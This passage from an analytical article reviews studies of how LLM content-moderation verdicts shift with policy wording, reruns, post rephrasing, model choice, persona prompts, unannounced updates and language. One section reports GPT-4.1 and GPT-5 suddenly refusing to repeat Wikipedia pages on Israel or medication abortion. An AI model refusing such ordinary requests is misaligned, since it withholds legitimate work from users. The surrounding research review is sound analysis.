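| Safe conduct first | A description of proper handling, then of what counts as unsafe | Possibly |

Three annotators compared the rewrites with the original on six points: how strong the obligation is, what conduct it covers, which exceptions apply, who has to justify themselves, which verdict applies in case of doubt, and how serious a risk must be. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% of the syntax, synonym and exception rewrites passed. The generator redid the remaining 3% until they passed. The annotators found only 30% of the other two kinds of rewrite unchanged, so they weren't simply approving everything.

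A lawyer might still object to some of the approved rewrites. For example, consent usually comes from the person concerned, while authorization might come from an employer. The exception rewrite also states that authorized sharing is acceptable, which the original clause only implies. Some changed verdicts may therefore reflect small differences in meaning. But a policy team that approved these rewrites would believe it had changed nothing, and the people it moderates would have no warning of a change.

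Models also change their verdicts without any rewording. To measure this jitter, Weng and colleagues ran the original prompt three times for each case, at the setting that should make a model's output most repeatable. Three runs make three pairs, so if the answers are safe, safe and unsafe, two of the three pairs disagree. Jitter is the share of disagreeing pairs, averaged over all cases. The measure of interest is then:

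excess flips = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − jitter

With DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, about 14% of verdicts changed when the exceptions were moved, and 5% changed between identical runs, which leaves an excess of 9.1 percentage points. A negative excess means that rewording the policy changed fewer verdicts than asking again with the same wording. This can happen by chance, or it may happen because the study compares each rewrite with the majority verdict of the three original runs, which is steadier than any single run.

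The cases came from two public collections of agent records, 300 from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge. Each ASSEBench record has two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a case clear if the two labels match and ambiguous if they don't. They used 150 of each, although only about 10% of ASSEBench is ambiguous. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 cases, and the other models judged 200 to 300. Four of the five are small, cheap models of the kind companies run in bulk. The fifth, GPT-5.6-sol, is the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family.

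### Effects of equivalent rewrites

The table shows jitter and then the excess flips for each kind of equivalent rewrite.

| Model | Cases | Jitter | Syntax | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 200 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
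| Gemini 3 Flash | 245 | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 200 | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

Weng and colleagues report 9.1% as the largest effect, but their results also include 10.4% for Gemini after changes of syntax. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on the other three small models. The estimates are rough, with a 95% interval of 3.2% to 14.6% for DeepSeek's 9.1%. Before the experiment, the researchers set 5% as the level at which an excess matters in practice. With all three rewrites combined, only Gemini is above it.

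Difficult cases don't explain the effect, because the four small models still had an excess of 2.7% to 6.5% on clear cases alone. The models also rarely flipped on the same cases, so there doesn't seem to be a fixed set of fragile cases that a platform could find and set aside.

Subtracting jitter is the right way to isolate the effect of wording, but it can make an inconsistent model look better than it is. After equivalent rewrites, GPT-5.4-mini changed about 8% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku about 4%. GPT-5.4-mini has the lower excess only because it changes so many verdicts even when the policy isn't reworded. Someone facing a suspension would presumably prefer the model that changes its verdict less often, whatever the cause.

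Text unrelated to the rules can also change verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review dates to the policy, as is common in real policy documents, between 2.5% and 10.5% of the small models' verdicts changed, before subtracting jitter. Of the 43 changes, 35 were from safe to unsafe. The researchers suspect that the models treat official-looking notes as a sign of strictness.

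The results for particular models are less reliable than the general pattern. Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a second policy, organised around ASSEBench's own categories of harm, and 750 new rewrites. GPT-5.4-mini went from being the least sensitive of the small models to rewording, with an excess of 1.1%, to the most sensitive, with 6.1%. Claude Haiku's excess fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. A platform would therefore have to run the test on its own policy. It would also have to repeat the test over time. When the researchers later reran it with the first policy, Gemini's excess had dropped from 7.6% to 3.2%, possibly because the provider had updated the model.

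### From a strict policy to a lenient one

For the second half of the test, Weng and colleagues wrote a strict and a lenient policy covering the same six kinds of conduct. Under the strict policy, sharing user data is unsafe unless the user explicitly authorized that exact recipient, and the model should answer "unsafe" when in doubt. Under the lenient policy, sharing is unsafe only if there is clear evidence that the user had not authorized the recipient or that the sharing caused significant harm, and the model should lean towards "safe".

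The models clearly respond to the policy's content. Switching the policy from strict to lenient changed 32% of Claude Haiku's verdicts, 35% of Gemini's, 59% of GPT-5.6-sol's, 61.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's and 70.5% of DeepSeek's. Each model judged 200 cases, and 515 of the 516 total changes were from unsafe to safe.

Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the models react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength" is too strong for this comparison, since switching to a lenient policy changed at least three times as many verdicts as any equivalent rewrite did. The conclusion fits smaller changes better. For all four small models, weakening "must not" to "should avoid" produced fewer excess flips than moving an exception did, although only the weaker obligation is meant to change the rule. With DeepSeek, the figures were −2.5% for the weaker obligation and 9.1% for the moved exception.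 GPT-5.6-sol was the only model to respond more to the weaker obligation, and only slightly.

The models may also overreact to a lenient policy. Human annotators gave the clear cases the same label under both a strict and a lenient standard, but the four small models changed their verdicts on 30% to 68% of them. These changes aren't necessarily mistakes, because the study's two policies may be further apart than the annotators' two standards. Weng and colleagues say that the size of the response should be proportional to the change in the policy, but they measure only the direction of the response.

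### A copyright case

In one of the clear cases, an agent republished copyrighted health information from a public website in a blog post. Both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek also labeled it "safe" in all three runs with the original policy, and again after the syntax changed.

When the exception moved to the front, the verdict changed to "unsafe". The model's stated reason was that the agent had republished copyrighted content without verifying authorization, which broke the rule against sharing private or confidential information. But the information came from a public website. Weng and colleagues suggest that putting the exception first made authorization look like the main test, and that the model then applied that test to the copyright notice.

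Replacing words with synonyms changed the verdict to "unsafe", as moving the exception had. This time DeepSeek gave a different reason, that publishing the post was a consequential action taken without checking permission. After the change of syntax, it had described the same conduct as harmless retrieval and paraphrasing of public information.

If the agent had been a person, the policy's wording would have determined both whether they were punished and which rule they were told they had broken. "It was on a public website" is a defence against a charge of sharing private information, but not against a charge of publishing without permission.

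A flip can also correct a wrong verdict. In another case, a model had repeatedly answered "unsafe" about an agent that had correctly refused an illegal request, but switched to "safe" when the policy's exception was moved.

### The summary score

Weng and colleagues combine their results into a Policy Invariance Score, where 1 is perfect:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess flips + 0.3 × wrong-way share + 0.3 × unreasonable share)

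Negative results count as 0. The wrong-way share is the fraction of strict-to-lenient flips that went from safe to unsafe, and it was close to zero for every model. The unreasonable share is the fraction of a model's flips that happened on clear cases after equivalent rewrites, where neither the case nor the policy gives a reason to flip.

| Model | Excess flips | Unreasonable share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
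| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 18% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.8% | 31% | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 31% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 43% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% to 26.6% | 29% | 0.03 to 0.41 |

Gemini's score is a range because the model often returned answers that the researchers' software couldn't interpret. The low end, 0.03, comes from counting every such answer as a flip.

GPT-5.6-sol has no excess flips, but 31% of its flips are unreasonable. These findings are compatible because excess flips are a share of all verdicts, after subtracting jitter, while unreasonable flips are a share of the flips alone, with nothing subtracted. GPT-5.6-sol changed about 5.5% of its verdicts after equivalent rewrites and 6.3% when nothing had changed, so rewording did not make it less stable, though some of those flips were still on clear cases.

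Of the 150 ASSEBench cases in the smaller samples, 100 were clear, and three of the five rewrites were equivalent. If a model's flips were scattered at random, 40% (two thirds of three fifths) would fall on clear cases under equivalent rewrites and so count as unreasonable. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share was lower, at 31%. Weng and colleagues take this figure as a sign that a more capable model still fails to be policy-invariant. It seems more likely that GPT-5.6-sol has a problem with jitter and little or no problem with wording. An unexplained flip on a clear case is bad for the person concerned whatever the cause, but redrafting the policy won't fix jitter.

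The score depends heavily on the unreasonable share, which accounts for about nine tenths of the points that DeepSeek loses. So a model that changed only one verdict in the test, on a clear case after a swap of synonyms, would have an unreasonable share of 100% and a score of 0. In the later run of the first policy, DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48, mostly because its unreasonable share fell from 43% to 29%. The separate figures are more useful than the score, and Weng and colleagues recommend publishing them alongside it.

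### From AI agents to people

All of these verdicts were about software agents, so applying the results to people's posts is an inference. There are reasons for and against making it.

In both tasks, a model receives a policy and a text and returns one of two answers. DeepSeek's confusion about authorization had little to do with whether a program or a person had published the blog post.

The policy in the experiment had only six rules, while Meta's runs to more than 26,000 words. One misplaced exception might matter less in a document of that length, or the model might miss it. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't cover policies with hundreds of clauses. Unsafe cases were also far more common in the experiment, at about 65% of the agent records compared with 2.7% of random Bluesky posts. Most posts clearly comply under any wording, so the share of all posts that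 flip should be much smaller than 9%, with the flips concentrated among posts that the model might plausibly flag.

Evidence from people's own writing, most directly the Spotify experiment described below, partly supports the inference. *Case as Judge* (2026), a proposal for moderation by precedent, also warns that minor changes in a policy's wording can alter decisions on unchanged content, citing earlier research on prompt formatting. It proposes deciding each new post without the policy text, by counting the labels on sufficiently similar stored cases as votes. Staff relabel the stored cases when the policy changes. This avoids the wording problem but brings back some of the relabelling that policy-as-prompt was meant to remove.

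*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) suggests the opposite problem, that models may respond too little when the policy changes. It tested four general models and four moderation systems on posts containing three slurs, which some people use as insults and members of the targeted groups use with pride. Community members had labelled each post by how the slur was used. Only the systems with the policy in the prompt could be steered, and explicit definitions changed their justifications more than their decisions.

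That is consistent with the large shifts from strict to lenient policies, because the instructions were different. A model can follow a lenient policy by allowing posts it is unsure about, without understanding them any better. A definition of reclaimed slurs helps only if the model can tell who is speaking and with what intent. If someone used a slur about their own group, a clearer policy might therefore improve the written explanation they receive without correcting the wrong decision.

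### The Spotify experiment

Palla and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to test different policy wordings on real users' written requests for custom playlists. Moderators at a large music platform helped label 2,115 requests. The reported results cover requests that broke no rule and five kinds of violation: harm, self-harm, hate, sexual content and attempts to trick the AI out of its restrictions.

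The researchers tested six versions of the policy: the original, one with altered punctuation, one with bullet points and sections, a concise one, a verbose one, and one in simple language for human annotators. They ran each version five times and averaged the results. Accuracy was highest with the bulleted version and lowest with the verbose one. It also varied depending on whether they supplied the policy as plain text or in a structured data format (XML, YAML or JSON).

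The version with altered punctuation and the concise version had almost the same overall accuracy (0.7890 and 0.7897), a difference of at most one or two requests. But their accuracy differed within individual categories, so they must have decided some requests differently.

This is another case of predictive multiplicity, caused by the policy's wording rather than the choice of model. Both versions are 79% accurate, but up to 42% of requests could get a right answer from one and a wrong answer from the other. A policy team that compared only overall accuracy would see no reason to prefer either version or to record a switch between them.

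This experiment is closer to ordinary moderation than the study of AI agents, but its controls are weaker. Nobody certified that the six styles meant the same thing, and some didn't quite. The original hate policy covers requests that incite violence or hatred, while the verbose version covers those with "the potential to incite or provoke" them. This broader rule may partly explain the verbose version's low accuracy. Palla and colleagues also report accuracy by category instead of counting individual flips, and they don't subtract jitter, so some of the difference between the two nearly equal styles may be noise.

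Larger models were less sensitive to style. With the most capable models tested, average accuracy was nearly the same for the bullet-point and annotator versions, but accuracy on hate was about five points higher with the annotator version. This is roughly in line with the result for GPT-5.6-sol. Both experiments suggest that better models are less sensitive to wording, but neither shows that the sensitivity disappears.

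### Why 95% of verdicts can stay the same

Majumdar and colleagues report much more reassuring figures from ModerationBench, their test on Bluesky posts. On the random posts, 95% of Gemma 4's verdicts and 96% of Qwen 3.5's stayed the same at all four levels of policy detail, from the label descriptions alone to the full policy text.

This doesn't contradict the other experiments, partly because the numbers aren't far apart. With an excess of 3% or 4%, the great majority of verdicts still stay the same. The experiments also changed different things. Adding enforcement rules and exceptions gives the model new information, so some verdicts should change. About 1% to 2% of the posts lost their flag when the model received the rationale and stayed unflagged after that, which is how a policy with more explanation should work. About another 1% gained a flag with the rationale and lost it with the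 full details.

About 95% of Gemma 4's verdicts stayed the same at every level of detail, mainly because almost all of the random posts are harmless. For the people at risk of being flagged, the changes are large relative to the number of flags. Out of 1,000 posts, about 50 verdicts changed at some level of detail, while Gemma 4 flagged about 43 posts with the full policy.

Every post with a changed verdict had a flag at one level and no flag at another. The only other posts with any flags are those that Gemma 4 flagged at all four levels, and there can't be more than 43 of them. So at most 93 posts ever got a flag, and for at least 50 of those, or 54%, the flag depended on how much of the policy the prompt contained. The same calculation for Qwen 3.5, with 40 changes and 38 flags, gives at least 51%. (The percentages are rounded, so "about half" is safer than either exact figure.)

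A typical Bluesky user can therefore expect the same verdict however detailed the policy is, but someone whose post is flagged at one level of detail has about a 50% chance, or less, of being flagged at all the others. Only people whose posts are flagged have reason to appeal, so the stability of verdicts on flagged posts matters more to them.

Majumdar and colleagues also looked at which label the models chose for posts that Bluesky had already moderated. Most changes were between related labels, such as two kinds of sexual content. The labels "rude" and "sexual" were the least stable.

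### The objection that these studies exaggerate

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score the answers. Many studies use software that looks for an answer in an exact form, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. If a new prompt leads the model to phrase the right answer differently, the software marks it wrong.

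Researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics and reading, with twelve prompt wordings for each. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt when they scored the model by the probability it assigned to each answer letter. When they instead had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the prompts fell from 28 percentage points to half a point.

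This is a good reason to distrust dramatic claims about prompts, but it applies less to the experiments on policies. Palla and colleagues restricted GPT-4o-mini to a fixed list of categories, so an unusual phrasing couldn't count as an error. Weng and colleagues accept the objection and designed their study around it by comparing plain "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, subtracting jitter and certifying the rewrites. They also reworded the policy itself, which defines the right answer in moderation, so a model that misreads the new wording is applying a different rule. Hua and colleagues instead reworded the instructions around questions whose answers don't depend on the prompt.

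Hua and colleagues' data also show that results on individual questions can vary with the wording even when the average is stable. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve wordings. The answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions, while at least one wording changed the result for the other 27%. On the hardest set, of graduate-level science questions, only 52% were consistent. Hua and colleagues see the 73% as evidence of stability, which is reasonable for ranking models but less reassuring when a model decides people's cases, because the wording could change the outcome for some of them.

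That 27%, however, is the combined effect of eleven alternatives to the first wording. If each alternative affected different questions, each would need to change the result for only about 2.5% of the questions. If the same questions were sensitive to many wordings, the rate for each wording would be higher. The 2.5% figure is close to the excess that Weng and colleagues found for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek.

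The objection does apply to Gemini 3 Flash in the policy-invariance study. The model's excess is 7.6% if the researchers exclude malformed answers and 26.6% if they count each one as a flip, so the larger figure mostly measures formatting. But a platform still has to decide what happens to a post when the model's answer is unreadable. If its software treats an unreadable answer as a violation, a formatting error can take down someone's post.

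## Experiments that reword the post, repeat the question or change the model

A platform can give two people different verdicts for the same conduct even if its policy never changes. They may have phrased the same remark differently, different models may have judged them, or the same model may have answered the same question differently. To separate these causes, researchers keep the policy fixed and change one other thing at a time.

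### Rewording the post

Dana's friend could have made the same joke by writing, "Dana, a tribunal should hear what you did to that sourdough," and the verdict should not change.

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) ran this kind of test on six guard models: a large and a small version each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. The test texts were chatbot answers to prompts from the hate-speech dataset ToxiGen, not people's posts. A small language model wrote the answers, rephrased each one several times, and discarded any rephrasing it judged to have changed the meaning. The guard models scored every version's safety from 0 to 1, where anything below 0.5 counts as unsafe.

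The researchers sorted the original answers into three bands by score. They counted an answer as flipped if at least one rephrasing got the opposite verdict.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (up to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
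| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

Rewording almost never changed a confident "safe" verdict, but it often changed a confident "unsafe" one. Pinneri and Louizos don't report how many answers fell into each band, but the unsafe bands were probably small. When they split the answers at 0.5 instead, 59.09% of the larger Llama Guard's unsafe answers flipped, and the smallest whole numbers that give this percentage are 13 out of 22. The 50% in the table may therefore come from fewer than 22 answers.

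Some of the flips may also be correct, because a language model that rephrases a hateful sentence can soften it. In one example, the original called for keeping mentally disabled people apart from society, and a rephrasing recommended this "for their own protection". Llama Guard's score rose from 0.26 for the original to 0.87 for the rephrasing. The check that rephrasings kept the same meaning was also weak. On a public test of sentence similarity, about 64% of the pairs that the checking model accepted as equivalent were equivalent. A stricter cut-off raised this to 92%, but the model then missed more than 90% of the equivalent pairs.

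Softening can't explain everything, because Llama Guard also inconsistently scored polite refusals that the researchers wrote and checked by hand. "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" averaged a safety score of 0.98, but for at least one question it scored 0.96 lower than a longer refusal, even though declining to answer is harmless whatever the question.

Unusual styles changed verdicts far more often than plain rewording did. When a language model rewrote answers that guard models had confidently rated safe as Shakespeare, legal prose, melodrama or pirate talk, between 6% and 49% of them got at least one "unsafe" verdict, depending on the guard model. The experiment didn't include real dialects, but it suggests that people whose ordinary writing looks unusual to the model may also be wrongly flagged.

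### Training the sensitivity away

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard model to give all versions of an answer nearly the same score. They usually set the shared target a little below the middle of the scores, because using the average pushed the models towards labelling everything safe. Flips fell from 36% to 15%, averaged over the three bands, and accuracy on a separate safety benchmark rose slightly for most of the models.

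This average exaggerates the improvement. The researchers also tried temperature scaling, which makes scores more or less extreme but never moves one across 0.5, so it can't change any verdict. It still cut the same average from 36% to 21% just by moving answers from one band to another.

Grouping the answers by verdict avoids this problem. Training reduced the average flip rate among unsafe answers from 68% to 45%. Among safe answers, the average rose from 1.6% to 2.6%, and the rate increased in five of the six models. Human reviewers judged 27 of every 1,000 random Bluesky posts unsafe. If a guard model flagged posts at that rate, the number of posts per 1,000 whose verdict depends on their wording would rise from about 34 to about 38. The training makes flags more stable, but it may not make moderation as a whole more stable when most posts are harmless.

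### Repeating the question

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, gave three open-weight models the same grading tasks three times without changing the prompt. They measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa, but it works with any number of runs and can give a small disagreement less weight than a complete reversal.

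One task was to decide which of two chatbots had handled a conversation better, or to call a tie. Alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3 gave the same answer in all three runs for only 61% of the conversations. A second task was to say whether a summary was consistent with an article, which is closer in form to a moderation verdict. Alpha on that task was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for the DeepSeek-R1 version and 0.79 for Qwen 3.

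Neither task is moderation, but an alpha value can be used to estimate how often a flagged post would get a different verdict on a second run. If a model flags 3% of posts, two runs that flagged posts at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 5.8%, of them. With an alpha of 0.79, two real runs would disagree 21% as often, or on about 1.2% of posts. In half of those cases, the first run flags the post and the second doesn't. About 99% of all verdicts would therefore stay the same, but about one in five flagged posts, or 0.6% of all posts, would not be flagged on a second run.

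Models were more consistent in the experiment closest to applying a written policy, in which Weng and colleagues reworded policies for judging records of AI agents. Jitter was between 0.7% and 6.8%. About 65% of the cases were unsafe, so the corresponding alphas are roughly 0.85 to 0.98. The explicit rules may have helped. Weng and colleagues also used the most repeatable setting, while Haldar and Hockenmaier let the models sample, choosing each word partly at random.

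Turning sampling off doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared three ways of getting an answer on the summaries and scored each by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Model | One run with sampling | Majority of three runs | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
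| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Without sampling, a model that finds two answers almost equally likely tends to give the same one every time. This treats people with identical posts alike, but it hides how close the case was. Taking a majority vote over three sampled runs requires three times as much computation, but it improves accuracy slightly and shows where the runs disagree.

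A model can give the same score every time and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and compared the scores with those of nine people, who agreed closely with one another. Llama 3 gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen 2.5 did so for 92.3%. But Llama's scores differed from the people's by 28 points on average, mainly because they were too high, and Qwen's differed by 19.

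Llama's scores also correlated less with people's (0.275 compared with 0.340), but their 95% intervals overlap so much that the difference could be chance. The intervals for the average error don't overlap. The experiment shows that a platform can't use self-consistency as a substitute for comparing verdicts with people's. It is too limited to establish that consistency makes a judge worse, because it tested only two models, on answers written by the tiny and outdated GPT-2.

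### Changing the model

When Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 the full Bluesky policy, the two models had the same F1 as each other, both on random posts and on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. Those scores give a platform little reason to prefer one model to the other.

The two models' labels for the moderated posts agreed with an AC1 of 0.78. Because the policy has eleven possible labels, including "no moderation", chance agreement under AC1 is below 10%. The models must therefore have given the same label to about 80% of the 1,000 posts and different labels to about 200, which is a clear case of predictive multiplicity.

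In many of the 200 cases, the two models' labels differ only in the kind of violation. Qwen 3.5 often called adult content "porn" where Gemma 4 called it "sexual" or "figurative", the label for sexual cartoons. In other cases, the labels differ on whether the author broke a rule at all. When one person wrote "Kill it with fire!" about a government, Gemma 4 passed the post as political commentary, while Qwen 3.5 labelled it a threat.

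Agreement was higher on the other sets, mainly because more of their posts are plainly harmless. Adding the detailed enforcement rules increased agreement between most pairs of models, while adding only the rationale had little effect. Changing the form of the guidance had about as much effect as changing the model. When Gemma 4 received typical past cases instead of the full written policy, 82% of the moderated posts kept the same label.

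Majumdar and colleagues also asked the models to quote the parts of the policy that supported each verdict. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 each cited about half of the policy's 177 rules, and 40% were cited by neither. The researchers then ranked the rules by how often each model cited them. The correlation between the two models' rankings was 0.82 where their verdicts matched and 0.58 where they differed. For Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.48.

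The researchers take this as a sign that the models interpret the policy differently. That may be true, but the citations are weak evidence for it because the models gave them only after the verdict. Whatever led to its verdict, a model that has just called a post rude will naturally quote the definition of rudeness, and one that has allowed the post will quote an exception.

Two of the researchers reviewed the disputes between Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 and did not reliably agree on which model was right. They could choose either model's decision, both or neither, and their choices agreed with a kappa of 0.27. Kappa was 0.25 when they judged which model had quoted better support. For disputes between "sexual" and "porn", they preferred Gemma 4's decision 89% of the time. For disputes between "rude" and "safe", they made the same choice in only 40% of cases. A platform can therefore settle some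 disagreements between models by checking the definitions, but on rudeness, a second person's judgment may be as open to dispute as a second model's.

### The same classifier trained forty times

This problem is older than policy-as-prompt. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained one toxicity classifier 40 times on the same labelled texts, changing only the random seed, a number that sets some of the classifier's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close to that of a widely used public model.

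At least two versions disagreed on about 30% of the test texts. The share was 38% for texts about race and 20% for misogynistic or misandrist ones, so the arbitrariness affected some groups more than others. Human annotators had been unanimous on some of the disputed texts.

A text counts as disputed if just one of the 35 versions gives a different answer from the rest. Two versions picked at random would differ on about 2% of all texts if every disputed text had only one outlier, and on about 15% if the versions always split evenly. The test sets were also deliberately difficult, so the rate on ordinary posts should be lower. Even so, an engineer would normally choose the seed arbitrarily, and Gomez and colleagues compare the result to a judge who decides by flipping a coin, which is unfair even when the decision is right.

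### Giving the model a political character

Prompts often tell the model what role to play as well as what the policy says. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested how much the role matters. They had six models answer a political questionnaire in the role of many invented characters from a collection of 200,000. For each model, they kept 400 characters whose answers were politically extreme, then had the model judge the same content in each of those 400 roles.

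Giving the models a character to play barely changed their overall accuracy. Qwen 2.5 classified 80.8% of 10,000 statements correctly without a character and 81.3% with one. But the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, flagged 36.7% of the statements when it played characters from the libertarian left and 31.5% when it played characters from the authoritarian right.

The differences were larger on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which the dataset labels as hateful. These are the shares that Llama 3.1 70B flagged:

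| Target of the abuse | Left-wing characters | Right-wing characters |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 70% | 51% |
| Left-wingers | 61% | 41% |
| Right-wingers | 63% | 76% |
| Republicans | 56% | 68% |

The model caught more abuse aimed at its assigned side. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B didn't show this pattern, and its left-wing characters flagged more abuse aimed at every group.

At least one of the 400 characters dissented on 96% of the political posts. With so many characters, one dissenter is easy to find, so average agreement is more informative. Kappa between characters from different political quadrants was 0.41 on the political posts and 0.84 on the general statements.

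Civelli and colleagues deliberately chose extreme characters, and no sensible platform would tell its moderation model to be a partisan, so ordinary role instructions should matter less. The experiment still shows that a prompt sentence unrelated to the policy can change whose abuse gets flagged, a risk that may not show up in accuracy scores.

### Unannounced updates

A platform that rents a model from another company may not keep the same one for long, because the provider can change which model a name such as "latest" refers to without the platform changing anything.

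*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to detect such changes. Every week, it submits fixed versions of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter that developers can use to check text. About every two weeks, it prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat the same pages and records when they refuse.

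In the summer of 2025, average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, but refusals on some topics changed suddenly. GPT-4.1's refusals of pages related to Israel rose substantially in August, and GPT-5 began refusing pages about medication abortion in early September, both without an announcement from OpenAI.

These refusal rates don't carry over to moderation, because refusing to repeat an encyclopedia article is different from ruling that a user broke a policy. Some of the variation may also be random or unrelated to the topic. In the first round, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals included the length of the page as a reason. A sharp rise in refusals on one subject is harder to explain this way. Weng and colleagues found a similar change with a written policy, when Gemini's sensitivity to rewording fell between two runs of the same experiment. Two people who post the same sentence a month apart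 may therefore be held to different standards, even if the policy's text hasn't changed.

### Two people with the same case

Suppose a model flags one person's post and judges a second person's identical case under slightly different conditions. The available results allow rough estimates of the chance that the model does not flag the second person's post.

| What differs for the second person | Chance that they go free | Basis |
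|---|---|---|
| Nothing, except that the model runs again | 0.5% to 5% | Jitter on AI agent records (Weng and colleagues) |
| The wording of the post | Up to 59% to 80%, depending on the guard model | Chatbot answers with several rewordings each (Pinneri and Louizos) |
| The model | 12% to 81% | Gemma 4 replaced by Qwen 3.5 on random Bluesky posts (Majumdar and colleagues) |
| The political role in the prompt | At least 14% | Libertarian left replaced by authoritarian right, Llama 3.1 70B (Civelli and colleagues) |

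The first row is based on the assumptions that the models flagged about as many cases as the human labels did and that half of the disagreements went from "unsafe" to "safe". The second row is an upper limit because it counts a flip if any of several rewordings changed the verdict, while the second person would have used only one.

The range for changing the model is wide because the published totals don't show which posts both models flagged. Out of 1,000 random posts, Gemma 4 flagged about 43 and Qwen 3.5 about 38, so at least 5 of the people Gemma 4 flagged would not be flagged by Qwen 3.5. The models made about 35 correct flags between them, but there were only 27 true violations, so they must have flagged at least 8 of the same posts. Switching to Qwen 3.5 would therefore clear at most 35 of the people Gemma 4 flagged.

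Dai and colleagues mainly tracked refusals, so there is no comparable estimate for drift. The rows also come from different kinds of text, so they can't be used to rank the causes reliably.

The people affected are unlikely to discover most of these differences. Someone whose post was removed can point to a similar post that stayed up, but they can't see which model or prompt produced either verdict. Examining the model that judged their post wouldn't be enough either, because, as Gomez and colleagues note, predictive multiplicity becomes visible only when someone compares the verdicts of several models.

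## Tests across languages

A post should also get the same verdict in any language, so the sourdough joke Dana's friend made should be judged the same way in Urdu as in English. Most researchers who study this compare a model's verdicts with human labels, separately for each language. A few instead give a model the same post in two languages and count how often its verdict changes. A good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

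### Two languages at 90% accuracy

Suppose a model judges 1,000 posts in English and the same 1,000 posts in Urdu, and gets 900 right in each language. There are only two possible verdicts, so a post that the model gets wrong in both languages still gets the same verdict in both. The verdicts differ only when the model is wrong in exactly one language:

posts with different verdicts = 100 + 100 − 2 × posts wrong in both languages

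Suppose a model judges the same 1,000 posts in two languages and gets 100 wrong in each. If it gets the same 100 wrong in both, no verdicts differ between the languages. If it gets a different 100 wrong in each, 200 differ. If the errors are independent, they overlap on about 10 posts, so about 180 verdicts differ. A table of accuracy by language would show 90% for both languages in all three cases.

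A model can also be equally accurate in two languages and still treat posts in them differently. In the 200-post case, every error in Urdu might be a wrongful flag and every error in English a missed violation. The model would then flag all 200 posts in Urdu and allow all 200 in English.

If a model is more accurate in one language than in another, some of its verdicts on the same cases must differ. For example, if it judged 1,000 cases in both languages and was right on 90% in English and 80% in Urdu, at least 100 verdicts would differ.

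*MrGuard* (2025), which introduces a guard model for several languages, defines the cross-lingual consistency score as the share of parallel examples with matching verdicts. In the example with 90% accuracy in both languages, that score could be anything from 80% to 100%.

### Guard models on translated conversations

The most widely reported scores by language come from PolyGuard, a test in 17 languages that shares its name with a guard model. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) lists F1 scores for many guard models on the part of the test that covers chatbots' replies.

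| Guard model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B (strict) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
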